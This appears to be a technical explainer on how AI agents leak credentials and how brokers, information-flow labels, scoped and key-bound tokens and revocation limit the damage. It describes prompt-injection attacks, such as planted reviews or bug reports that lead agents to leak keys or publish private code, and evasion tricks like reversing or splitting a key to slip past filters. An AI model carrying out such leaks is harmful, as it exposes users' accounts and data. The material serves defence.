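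Fixed rules can check what the agent requests but not why it makes the request. If a planted review persuades the agent to book the collection for the wrong day, the request has the same form as a correct one. A booking may also include a note to the driver, and the agent could put anything it has read into that note. Even a read-only connection has some risk, because the user's appointments enter the agent's context and the broker can't control where the agent copies them.

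Approval catches some of these cases if the user reads the request. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, reports that Amazon's top security engineer considers human approval unreliable because people are inconsistent and repetition makes the process less effective. A broker can reduce the problem by asking rarely and showing the actual request, with the date, address and price, instead of the agent's description. That may be enough for someone who returns one kettle, but an office that sends forty parcels a week will probably start approving them by habit.

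Someone also has to write the rules for every service and keep them up to date. Rules that are too loose are harder to notice than rules that are too strict, because they don't block legitimate requests the way an overly strict rule blocked the FRED connection. AgentCore's default role was too loose, and more than eight months passed after Zenity reported the problem before it found that AWS had narrowed the role.

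## Can software stop a secret on its way out?

Software can stop many leaks even when the secret is already in the agent's context. The agent has to act to disclose a secret, for example by filling in a form, opening a web address, calling a tool or sending a message, and code outside the model can inspect that action before it takes effect. A broker's request rules work at this point, as did the check that Cheong and colleagues ran before a form was submitted.

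Suppose the agent returning the kettle opens the courier's account page to look up the collection fee, and the page displays the user's API key. The key is then in the agent's context when it goes back to the shop's returns form, which has a free-text comments box.

### Searching for the secret

The simplest check searches outgoing text for anything that looks like a secret. If the courier's keys are always `ck_` followed by eight letters or digits, a search for that pattern catches all of them, including keys the software has no record of. The software can also check outgoing text for exact matches with the user's saved secrets. This can find a password that looks like an ordinary word, but it misses any unsaved secret.

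Both methods compare characters, so they fail when the characters change. The table uses a made-up key, `ck_7Qm2Tz9L`.

| What the agent sends | Pattern | Exact comparison |
|---|---|---|
| `ck_7Qm2Tz9L` | Found | Found |
| `L9zT2mQ7_kc`, the key written backwards | Missed | Missed |
| `ck_7Qm` in one box and `2Tz9L` in the next | Missed | Missed |
| A screenshot of the account page | Missed | Missed |

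A more careful check can undo common encodings, join neighbouring boxes and read the text in images. But a language model can rewrite a string in more ways than a programmer can anticipate. *Silent Egress* (2026) notes that a four-character piece of a secret looks harmless by itself, and recommends comparing requests across a whole session and limiting how many the agent can make.

Pattern matching also causes false alarms, because order numbers and tracking codes can have the same format as a key. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 values in a week, one of them is a real secret, and the pattern wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The software then raises about 20 false alarms and one real one, and blocking every flagged value would make about 20 legitimate steps fail.

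Exact comparison almost never raises a false alarm over a long random token, though a saved PIN of `4471` could match part of a phone number. The check also needs a record of where each secret belongs, or it will block the courier's password on the courier's own login page. With that record, exact comparison is worth having because it takes little computation and many accidental leaks are plain copies. It would have caught the OpenClaw agent that typed its whole credential store into an email box.

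### Limiting where data can go

An allowed-host list names the sites the agent may contact, and the software blocks requests to any others. For the kettle, the list would contain the shop, the courier and the calendar. The software would block a request to an attacker's server however well the agent had disguised the key. But because the shop is on the list, the agent could still put the courier's key in the comments box or in a public review on the shop's site.

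The software has to check web addresses as well as forms, because an address can carry data. If the agent opens `https://parcels.example/help?ref=ck_7Qm2Tz9L`, the site's server receives the whole address, including the key, and probably records it in a log. Loading an image from such an address has the same effect. PromptArmor, a security company, found that messaging apps that display link previews can fetch an address as soon as the agent includes it in a message, even if the agent never opens it. It reports that OpenClaw is exposed to this by default when used through Telegram.

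OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites isn't enough for an agent that browses widely. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link that starts on a trusted site can end on an attacker's. A strict list also produces frequent false alarms. OpenAI therefore checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation:

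1. A crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts records the addresses it finds on the public web.
2. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, the agent can open it.
4. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try a different site or shows the user a warning with the address in it.

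An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secret. The crawler would not have recorded an address containing the courier's key, so the agent couldn't open that address unnoticed.

The rule aims only to stop the agent from quietly leaking the user's data through the address itself. OpenAI says the rule doesn't guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions, that a site won't try to manipulate the user, or that browsing is safe in general. The rule also doesn't cover what the agent types into a form on a page it has opened. A strict version would interrupt much of the kettle errand, because a customer's own order page isn't on the public web.

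Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* is an outside view by a researcher who reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in early 2023. The researcher considers the rule a significant improvement but not a complete fix, because an agent's choice of which public addresses to open can still reveal small amounts of information. This could matter more for a six-digit code than for a long token. The researcher suggests stopping the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. Some of OpenAI's developers may also not apply the rule in their products, since an earlier protection was missing from the Mac and iPhone apps.

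#### Chrome's limits for each task

Google's design for Chrome limits which sites the agent can use during a task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of origins. The agent can read pages from read-only origins, and it can also click and type on read-writable ones. In the kettle task, the calendar could be read-only, while the shop and the courier would be read-writable. The bank would be in neither set, so the model would receive nothing from it, even if the shop's page showed the bank's content in a frame.

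A separate component decides which origins are relevant to the task. It doesn't receive untrusted web content, so a planted review can't directly cause it to add an attacker's site. Chrome also restricts model-written addresses to known public ones, much as OpenAI does. Another model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto the action. The critic receives only a description of the action, which protects it from hidden instructions but leaves it less information for judging the action.

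Google's first release tracked only the read-writable set. This may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found early in 2026 that Gemini in Chrome could read a frame from another site. Even the full design lets data from any readable site go to any writable one, so it wouldn't stop the courier's key from reaching the shop. Parker doesn't report how often the limits stop attacks.

### Following the data

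Information-flow control can separate the courier's key from the shop because it tracks where data came from. Dorothy Denning described the approach for ordinary computer systems in 1976. The software attaches a label to each piece of data, listing who may receive it. When the agent makes something new, the new item may go only to recipients that appear on the labels of everything used to make it. If the inputs have the sets of permitted readers *R*₁ and *R*₂, the result has:

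*R* = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂

The software lets the agent send the result to a site only if that site is in *R*. In the kettle errand:

1. The agent reads the API key on the courier's page, and the software labels it {user, courier}.
2. The agent reads the order number on the shop's page, and the software labels it {user, shop}.
3. The agent writes a comment for the returns form that contains the order number and the key written backwards. Only the user is on both labels, so the comment's label is {user}.
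4. Before the comment enters the form, the software checks whether the shop is on its label. It isn't, so the software blocks the action or asks the user.

The software doesn't need to recognise the key, so writing it backwards or splitting it makes no difference. But the software can't detect which parts of the context the model used, so it treats all of them as used. Once the agent has read the key, even the comment "The lid is cracked" gets the label {user}, and the agent can no longer fill in the shop's form without approval.

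Newer systems reduce this problem by hiding sensitive data from the main model behind names such as `[var_3]`, much like Browser Use's placeholders for passwords. If a task requires reading the hidden text, for example to summarise it, a second model with no access to tools reads it.

A second kind of label marks data as trusted, such as the user's request, or untrusted, such as a stranger's review. If untrusted text has influenced the agent, the software can block a purchase or a message even when no secret is involved.

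#### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025 applied these ideas to agents. In Google DeepMind's CaMeL, the main model writes its plan as code, and nothing the tools return can change the plan. Microsoft's FIDES is more flexible and lets its main model choose to read a hidden value, but the software then restricts what the agent may do. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that such defences reduced task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks.

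Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, after the researchers removed misjudged cases, and the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels or rules | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
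| Labels and rules, nothing hidden | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with hidden data | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The rules stopped every attack, and hiding data recovered some of the lost performance. The paper emphasises that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic agent under the same rules. But average task completion across the four areas fell from about 84% with no rules to 50% with FIDES. FIDES did better with o1, a stronger model, and both models are now old. Some of the loss was deliberate, because many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the rules blocked these tasks because prompt injections work the same way.

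Microsoft has since added FIDES, as an experimental feature, to its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes a coding agent that reads a public bug report containing a hidden instruction to publish the project's `.env` file. The agent is allowed to open the file, but the software labels its contents private. The tool for posting public comments accepts only public data, so the software blocks the agent's comment.

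This protection depends on correct labels. If a developer forgets to label a tool's output, the software treats it as trusted and public, so a secret from that tool could go straight into a comment.

#### Labels in the browser

Labels are harder to apply in a browser, because one page can contain a shop's own text, a stranger's review and the user's card details. SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built for the open-source browser BrowserOS, labels data only by its origin. When the agent tries to write data from one origin into a page on another, SOPGuard stops and asks the user.

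Without SOPGuard, BrowserOS running GPT-5.4 copied the requested private data from other sites into an attacker's form in every run for nine of the ten kinds of source site, and in 81% of runs for the tenth. SOPGuard prevented all such transfers across the benchmark and added 2% to 6% to the running time.

SOPGuard would prompt the user for approval before the courier's key went into the shop's form. It would also prompt the user before the agent entered a free day from the calendar, although the user wants that transfer. Because SOPGuard checks only transfers between sites, it misses leaks within a single site. In 25 runs of the social-network attack mentioned earlier, which copies a recovery email address into a public profile, it never prompted the user and the attack always succeeded.

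Those runs come from *SPIDES*, which uses finer labels. The user lists the sites whose operators they trust, and those operators label individual parts of their pages. The shop could label a review as untrusted and a saved card as readable only by the user and the shop. SPIDES blocked the profile attack in all 25 runs because the instruction in the private message was untrusted and saving the profile was an action on the user's account.

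The researchers built 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. For the 50 attacks that used planted instructions, they assumed the worst case, replacing the main model's response with the attacker's chosen actions once the instruction reached it. SPIDES stopped every attack, while 53% to 73% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. The next table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed, calculated from the paper's results for two groups of tasks.

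| Model | No protection | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

This loss is much smaller than the one FIDES had on AgentDojo, although the tasks and models differ and the researchers approved every request in these runs. Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES partly because its provider's safety filters had blocked some tasks with credentials in an attached document, and hiding the credentials from the main model avoided some of those blocks. SPIDES also roughly doubled the cost of a task, to between $0.37 and $1.42.

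SPIDES is weaker against accidental leaks. It lets the agent send private data to any site if nothing untrusted has influenced the agent. If the agent simply misunderstood the returns form and put the courier's key in the comments box, SPIDES would allow it. Preventing such leaks, which are common in ordinary work, would require a stricter rule for credentials, like the one in Microsoft's example that keeps private data out of public comments.

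Websites would also have to add the labels. SPIDES treats unlabelled text on a trusted site as public, so an API key on an unlabelled settings page would have no protection. SOPGuard needs nothing from websites, which makes it easier to adopt now.

### Asking the user

These systems often ask the user for approval when a rule doesn't permit an action. SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. SPIDES's perfect score against attacks also assumes that the user rejects every request an attacker has influenced, which a real user might not do.

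Kolluri and colleagues cite research from 2011 and 2016 as evidence that frequent interruptions make people approve security prompts without considering them. Their study and the SPIDES study both simulated the user's decisions, so neither shows how often a person would approve a leak.

Labels can at least reduce the number of prompts, because the software needn't ask about actions the rules permit. Kolluri and colleagues tested agents on AgentDojo using the model o3-mini and counted the approvals each agent needed for the tasks it completed. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 on average. Adding labels reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when planning. It completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 24.3% for the agent that always asked.

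Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten. But a user who vouches for an email with a hidden instruction also approves that instruction, so this works best for short documents that the user has read.

The prompt also needs to give the user enough information to make a decision, which "Allow the agent to continue?" does not. OpenAI's link warning is better because it shows the address and says that the address may contain information from the conversation, but few users would recognise a disguised key in a long address. Kolluri and colleagues recommend showing the data's labels and source, though they haven't designed or tested such a prompt. For the courier's key, a useful prompt could contain the following.

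| What to show | Example |
|---|---|
| What the agent is sending | An API key ending in `z9L` |
| Where it came from | Your account page at the courier |
| Where it would go | The comments box on the shop's returns form |
| Why the software stopped | The shop isn't an approved recipient for this key |
| What may have influenced the agent | A customer review on the kettle's page |

As with a broker's approval requests, these details should come from the software's own records, because a planted instruction could make the model describe the key as a "return reference". The safest option should also be the default, so a user who dismisses the prompt without reading it doesn't send the key.

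Software that recognises a credential on its way to a third party should usually refuse to send it rather than ask the user. Returning a kettle, for example, never requires giving the shop the courier's key, so a prompt would only give the user a chance to approve a mistake. Some tasks do require sharing a key, such as connecting a courier account to an online shop that the user runs. The user can enter that key personally on the shop's settings page.

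## What limits the damage when a token is stolen?

The damage depends on what the token permits, how long it works, where services accept it, and whether it works without a key that the thief doesn't have.

Suppose the user wants a coding agent to check the parcel-tracking program for errors. The code is in one repository, but the user can reach 40 on the same site, including an employer's. The agent could hold either of these tokens:

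| | Broad token | Narrow token |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Read and change all 40 repositories | Read one repository |
| Lifetime | No expiry | Ten minutes |
| Audience | Every service the site runs | The repository service |
| What a thief can do in the first minute | Copy or damage any of the 40 projects | Copy one project |
| What a thief can do the next day | The same | Nothing |

The short lifetime may not protect that one project, because a script can copy a small repository in seconds. It does protect against a thief who finds the token later in a log, a transcript or a published file. Many of the secrets in Apiiro's study of saved approvals had been public for months, long after a ten-minute token would have expired. As with the calendar's tokens, the short lifetime doesn't help if a refresh token leaks too.

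A narrow scope also limits how a token can be misused. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 incident in which a malicious bug report in a public repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. The attacker didn't need to steal the token, because the agent itself used it, and the token covered every repository the user could access. A ten-minute lifetime would hardly have helped, but a token limited to the public repository would have prevented the agent from reading the private ones.

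A token's audience, meaning the service it was issued for, limits where a stolen copy works. A site's billing service should reject a token issued for its repository service, even though the same company issued it. This works only if each service checks the audience.

### Starting with less

An agent can begin with few permissions and request more when a task needs them. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the steps for tools that use OAuth:

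1. The agent's program calls a tool server without a token. The server refuses and names the scope it needs, such as `files:read`.
2. The program asks for a token with that scope, and the user consents.
3. Later the agent tries to save a file. The server refuses again, this time naming `files:write`.
4. The program requests a new token that covers both scopes.

Because each new request includes the earlier scopes, permissions build up during a long task. A thief who copies the token at the end gets every permission the agent needed along the way, so it is safer to start each unrelated task with a fresh authorization. If a server doesn't name a scope, the program requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is meant to be minimal under the protocol, but the server's operator decides what goes on it.

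### Trading a broad token for a narrow one

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a request in which a program presents one token and asks the authorization server for another. A broker could keep the user's general token for the courier's systems and trade it for a narrow one just before the agent books the kettle's collection. The main fields would be:

| Field | What it contains | Value for this booking |
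|---|---|---|
| `subject_token` | Proof of the person the request is for | A token that identifies the user |
| `actor_token` | Proof of who will act | A token that identifies the agent |
| `resource` | Where the new token will be used | `https://bookings.courier.example` |
| `scope` | What the new token should permit | `collections:create` |

The new token might contain this:

```
{
  "sub": "user@example.com",
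  "aud": "https://bookings.courier.example",
  "scope": "collections:create",
  "iat": 1796638200,
  "exp": 1796638260,
  "act": { "sub": "kettle-agent" }
}
```

The token expires 60 seconds after it is issued, as in one of the standard's examples. Its `act` field names the agent, so the courier can distinguish the agent's bookings from the user's in its log. Without an `actor_token`, the exchange produces what the standard calls impersonation, and the courier can't tell the two apart. If one agent passes work to another, the token can list the chain of agents, but the courier may consider only the current actor when it decides what to allow.

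A careless request can still produce a powerful token, because a program that asks for two scopes at three services is requesting both scopes at all three. The authorization server should also make the program prove its own identity, because otherwise anyone with a stolen token could trade it for others. Revoking the original token doesn't automatically cancel the tokens obtained from it, which is a good reason to keep the new tokens short-lived.

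Developers can't assume that a service supports this. The draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, April 2026) notes that existing standards supply the parts for delegation but no consistent way to represent the acting agent across different kinds of token. The Model Context Protocol's authorization group lists token exchange on a user's behalf as a topic for discussion.

### Why a tool server must not pass a token on

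The Model Context Protocol forbids the courier's tool server from forwarding the agent's token to a mapping company, even though that would be the easiest design when the server needs the company to check a collection address. The ban remains in the version dated 28 July 2026, which the protocol's website lists as current.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a tool server to reject any token that wasn't issued for it, and to call other services only with a separate token from each service's authorization server. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons. If both companies accepted the same token, an intruder at the mapping company could use it to book collections at the courier. Requests might also appear in the mapping company's log under the wrong caller, which would make a theft harder to investigate. Forwarding a token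 can bypass controls such as rate limits, and a thief could extract data by sending a stolen token through a server that doesn't check it.

The ban depends on several parties. The agent's program must name the intended server when it requests a token, even if the authorization server ignores the name. OpenAI's *Authentication*, a guide for developers who connect tools to ChatGPT and Codex, tells them to copy that name into the token's audience and to check it on every request. If a developer skips either step, the token may also work on other servers.

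Many tools also fall outside these rules. Authorization is optional in the protocol, and tools that run as local programs normally take their credentials from the computer's environment. The audience check doesn't protect a static API key stored there, and about half the servers in Astrix's survey relied on such keys.

Even when a token has the correct audience, a thief who copies it can use it at that service until it expires, because the protocol and ChatGPT both send access tokens as bearer tokens.

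### A token that needs a private key

A sender-constrained token closes this gap because it works only together with a private key held by its rightful user. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define one that works over ordinary web requests:

1. The agent's program creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, ideally in hardware that signs messages but never releases the key, and shares the public key.
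2. The program requests an access token and attaches a message signed with the private key.
3. The authorization server checks the signature and ties the token to the public key. It can do this by putting the key's thumbprint, a short hash of it, inside the token.
4. The program signs a new proof for every request and sends it with the token.
5. The service checks the proof against the request and the token before it replies.

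When the agent books the kettle's collection, the main part of the proof might look like this, with made-up values:

```
{
  "jti": "b8Tz4QmW1xKe7LdY",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://bookings.courier.example/collections",
  "iat": 1796638205,
  "ath": "Q3vX8nLr5TzKc1WmYp0JdE7uHs2BgAf9RiNo6VtZxCk"
}
```

The proof contains its own identifier (`jti`), the request's method (`htm`) and address (`htu`), the time the program created the proof (`iat`), and a hash of the access token (`ath`). The proof's header contains the public key. In the standard's examples, a token includes that key's thumbprint.

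The standard lists twelve checks for the service to make. The most important are that the signature matches the public key in the proof, that the method and address match the request, and that the proof is recent. The hash must also match the access token, and the public key must match the thumbprint tied to that token.

| What the thief has | Result |
|---|---|
| The token alone | The service rejects the request because it has no proof. |
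| The token and a new key pair made by the thief | The signature is valid, but the thumbprint doesn't match. |
| The token and an old proof, edited to name a different address | The signature no longer matches the contents. |
| The token and an unused, recent proof | It can work, but only for the same method and address. |
| The token and the private key | The thief can make any request the token permits. |

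A proof's signature doesn't cover the body of the request or the part of the URL after the question mark, so a thief who intercepted a proof for booking a collection could attach it to a booking with a different collection address. The service can reject reused proofs by remembering each proof's identifier, and HTTPS makes proofs difficult to intercept.

An attacker who briefly runs code inside the agent's program can also sign proofs with future dates and copy them out to use later. The service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value supplied by the service. Even without this requirement, the attacker can't prepare proofs for access tokens that don't exist yet, because each proof contains the token's hash.

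DPoP protects a token only if both ends support it. A service that doesn't recognise DPoP will probably accept the token as an ordinary bearer token. The authorization server can still tie the refresh token alone to the key, so a stolen access token works until it expires but the thief can't renew it. Google's option to tie a calendar refresh token to the user's device gives similar protection.

#### Audience checks or keys?

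Fett and colleagues argue that audience restrictions have proved too cumbersome for many deployments and that tying tokens to keys is simpler and more robust. The Model Context Protocol instead requires audience checks and sends bearer tokens. Its website lists two authorization extensions, neither of which is DPoP.

Binding a token to a key, as DPoP does, protects against more kinds of theft than an audience check does. An audience check stops a dishonest tool server from using the agent's token at a different service, while DPoP also stops an outsider from using it at the service it was meant for. But an audience check is easier to add to existing software, since the agent's program doesn't have to protect a private key or sign every request.

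According to OpenAI's guide, ChatGPT presents a certificate when it connects to a tool server, and the server can require one. The server could then reject a stolen token sent from a thief's laptop. The certificate identifies ChatGPT, not a particular user, so it doesn't tie each token to its owner as DPoP does.

### The same idea for cookies

Device Bound Session Credentials, the system that Ackerman and colleagues describe, gives a browser's session cookie similar protection. For the shop, it would work like this:

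1. When the user signs in, the browser creates a key pair for the session and stores the private key in the computer's security hardware.
2. The shop records the public key and issues a cookie that lasts only a few minutes.
3. When the cookie expires, the shop sends the browser a challenge. The browser signs it, and the shop issues a new cookie.

A thief who copies the cookie can use it for a few minutes but can't renew it. This would also have limited the damage if the OpenClaw agent in Kirk and Daly's test had managed to copy cookies from the user's browser.

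Unlike DPoP, the system doesn't require a signature on every request, so the shop needs to change only its sign-in and renewal steps. But each website has to adopt it. In April 2026, Google announced the system's general release in Chrome 146 on Windows, with macOS to follow. On a computer without suitable hardware, Chrome falls back to ordinary cookies. Sessions in Firefox or Safari may not have this protection.

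Neither system helps if the attacker controls the agent. A planted instruction can make the agent request a collection, and the agent's software will sign that request as it would any other. Fett and colleagues conclude that DPoP can't prevent the same problem with malicious code in a web application. As with misuse through a broker, only narrow permissions and approval limit what such an attacker can do.

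### A passkey for agents

Ganesan's proposal, the Agent Authenticator, combines a protected key with limits that the user sets. It treats the model and every program the model starts as untrusted. A separate program, the authenticator, controls the keys, which stay in secure hardware. The runtime, the software that launches the agent and manages its network connections, reports which site the agent has reached.

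Setting up the courier would work as follows:

1. The authenticator creates a key pair that works only for the courier.
2. The user reads a plain-language mandate, which might permit the agent to track parcels and book one collection before Friday, and require fresh approval for the booking.
3. The user signs the mandate with an ordinary passkey. The courier stores it with the agent's public key.

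When the agent later tries to book, the runtime takes the courier's origin from the live connection. The model can request an action but can't choose the origin that goes into the signature, so an agent that lands on a fake courier site has no key for that site. The authenticator checks the mandate and sends a summary of the booking to the user's phone. If the user approves, the authenticator signs the request, and the courier verifies it and issues a short-lived token protected by DPoP.

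Each signature includes a counter that must increase. If the counter hasn't increased, the courier revokes the key because someone may have cloned it. An agent can pass part of its task to another agent only if the mandate allows this, and the second agent can't receive wider permissions than the first.

Ganesan compares the design with five real incidents and judges that it would have blocked three and contained two. These are the designer's own judgements, since no one has built the full system. The bug-report attack is one of the two contained cases, because the mandate would limit the agent to named repositories. But if the user's task needed both a private and a public repository, the mandate would name both, and a planted instruction might still get the agent to copy code from one to the other.

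The hardware also can't identify which program on a laptop requested a signature. The authenticator checks this in software, but an attacker with administrator rights could defeat the check. Users may approve requests without reading them. Services would have to accept the new signatures, and for those that don't, the authenticator would fall back on a broker with ordinary tokens.

#### Session keys issued by a website

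In *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, Kim and Kim (2026) built a smaller system in which a website recognises agents as separate visitors. The user gives an agent a low, medium or high trust level and chooses which account details agents at each level can read. A key server then creates a secret session key, which the agent can collect only once.

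To sign in, the agent combines the key with a random number from the website and sends back the result. The website gets the same key from the key server, repeats the calculation and compares the results. Sessions last five minutes for low-trust agents, one hour for medium-trust agents and two hours for high-trust agents.

In the tests, every agent with a valid key signed in, and every attempt with an invalid key failed. A low-trust agent could read the user's e-mail address but not the phone number. The website ended each session on time. Kim and Kim ran only five trials for each condition, and no attacker tried to get around the rules. The results show that the prototype works as intended, but they don't measure how well it resists attack. Signing in and fetching the permitted data took more than two minutes on average.

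| | Agent Authenticator | Kim and Kim's website |
|---|---|---|
| Secret used to sign in | A private key that stays in hardware | A shared key that the agent and the website both receive |
| How the user sets limits | A signed mandate for services, actions and time | A trust level and a list of readable details |
| Does the proof name the site? | Yes | No |
| Evidence | An informal analysis | A working prototype and a small test |

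The agent's answer doesn't name the site, so a fake site could pass along the real site's random number and use the agent's answer to sign in. The Agent Authenticator should resist this attack because the runtime puts the fake site's origin in the signature. But Kim and Kim's system does solve a problem with the shop's cookie, which lets the agent do nearly anything the user can do on the site. A separate session for the agent can be shorter and show it less.

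### One theft from hundreds of companies

A company that connects many customers' accounts may hold tokens for all of them. Salesloft's Drift was a chat agent that businesses put on their websites, and many connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support requests.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that intruders used stolen Drift tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025. Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. Salesloft traced the theft to an intruder who had access to its GitHub account from March to June and later reached Drift's cloud systems, where they took customers' OAuth tokens.

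The intruders didn't need the customers to click on anything or reveal a password. Two-factor authentication didn't stop them either, because the tokens were proof that the customers had already approved Drift's access.

The thieves also searched the exported records for more credentials, including passwords and keys for Amazon's cloud. These could give them access to services that had never been connected to Drift. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, found 104 of its API tokens in its stolen data. It replaced them all and reported no suspicious activity involving them.

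Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Eight days later, Google advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised, because the intruders had also used Drift tokens to read e-mail in a small number of Google Workspace accounts.

Okta, another Drift customer, reported that the thieves tried to use its token and failed. Okta had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from approved internet addresses. This restriction is a crude form of sender constraint, but it required no new protocol. DPoP would have helped only if Drift had kept its private keys where the thieves couldn't reach or use them. Narrower scopes would have reduced how much data the thieves could get from each customer, regardless of how Drift stored the tokens.

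### Finding out that a token has leaked

A copied token usually leaves the original in place, so its owner may notice nothing. Some services detect theft by changing the refresh token each time a program uses it, and the Model Context Protocol requires this for programs that can't keep a secret of their own. Reuse detection adds an alarm:

1. The calendar program exchanges refresh token A for a new access token and refresh token B. The authorization server marks A as used.
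2. A thief who copied A earlier presents it.
3. The server sees A a second time and knows that two parties may have it, but it can't tell which is the thief.
4. It revokes B too, so both parties lose access and the user has to sign in again.

The alarm also works if the thief uses A first, but only once the real program tries to use A. If the agent checks the calendar once a month, the thief could have access for weeks. Reuse detection also causes false alarms, for example when a network failure prevents the program from receiving B and it tries A again.

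Secret scanning finds tokens that someone has published. GitHub searches public repositories for keys in known providers' formats and notifies the provider, which may revoke the key or warn its owner. Scanning works well for tokens with a distinctive prefix and poorly for passwords. A warning helps only if someone acts on it, and GitGuardian found old secrets still working years later, which suggests that people often don't.

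A decoy token is a fake credential that gives access to nothing and alerts its owner when someone tries it. A developer might put one in a project's `.env` file next to the real keys. A thief who copies the file can't easily tell which keys are real, and an alert means that the real keys may have leaked too. Alerts are less reliable when a coding agent works on the project, because it might try the decoy while fixing a bug. A lack of alerts also doesn't prove that the keys are safe, since a thief may use only one of the real ones.

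### What to do after a leak

Suppose the user learns that the agent read a page with planted instructions on Monday, while it had access to the shop, the calendar and the courier's API key. The user should respond in this order:

1. **Revoke the tokens.** Cancel the courier's key and remove the agent's program in the calendar account's settings. This comes first because it can stop a thief before anyone knows how the leak happened. Some services check only a token's signature, audience, scope and expiry, so an access token may keep working for a short time after the user revokes it. Tokens obtained through an exchange may need separate revocation.
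2. **End the sessions.** Sign out of every device at the shop, and clear any session that the agent's cloud browser has kept. Changing the password may leave a stolen cookie working.
3. **Rotate the credentials.** Before creating a new courier key, turn off the tool or setting that leaked the old one, or the new key may leak the same way. Then put the new key in a broker, not the chat. Replace any other password or key that the thief could have read with the stolen tokens, as Cloudflare did.
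4. **Review the logs.** Check each service's own records from Monday until the revocation, because the agent's account of what it did may be wrong. Look for changes that would outlast the stolen token, such as a new API key, an e-mail forwarding rule or a different delivery address.
5. **Purge the transcripts.** Delete the secrets from chat histories, the agent's memory, screenshots and logs. This comes last because those records may be the only evidence of what leaked. A company that still needs them for an investigation should keep one copy where neither the agent nor most staff can read it.
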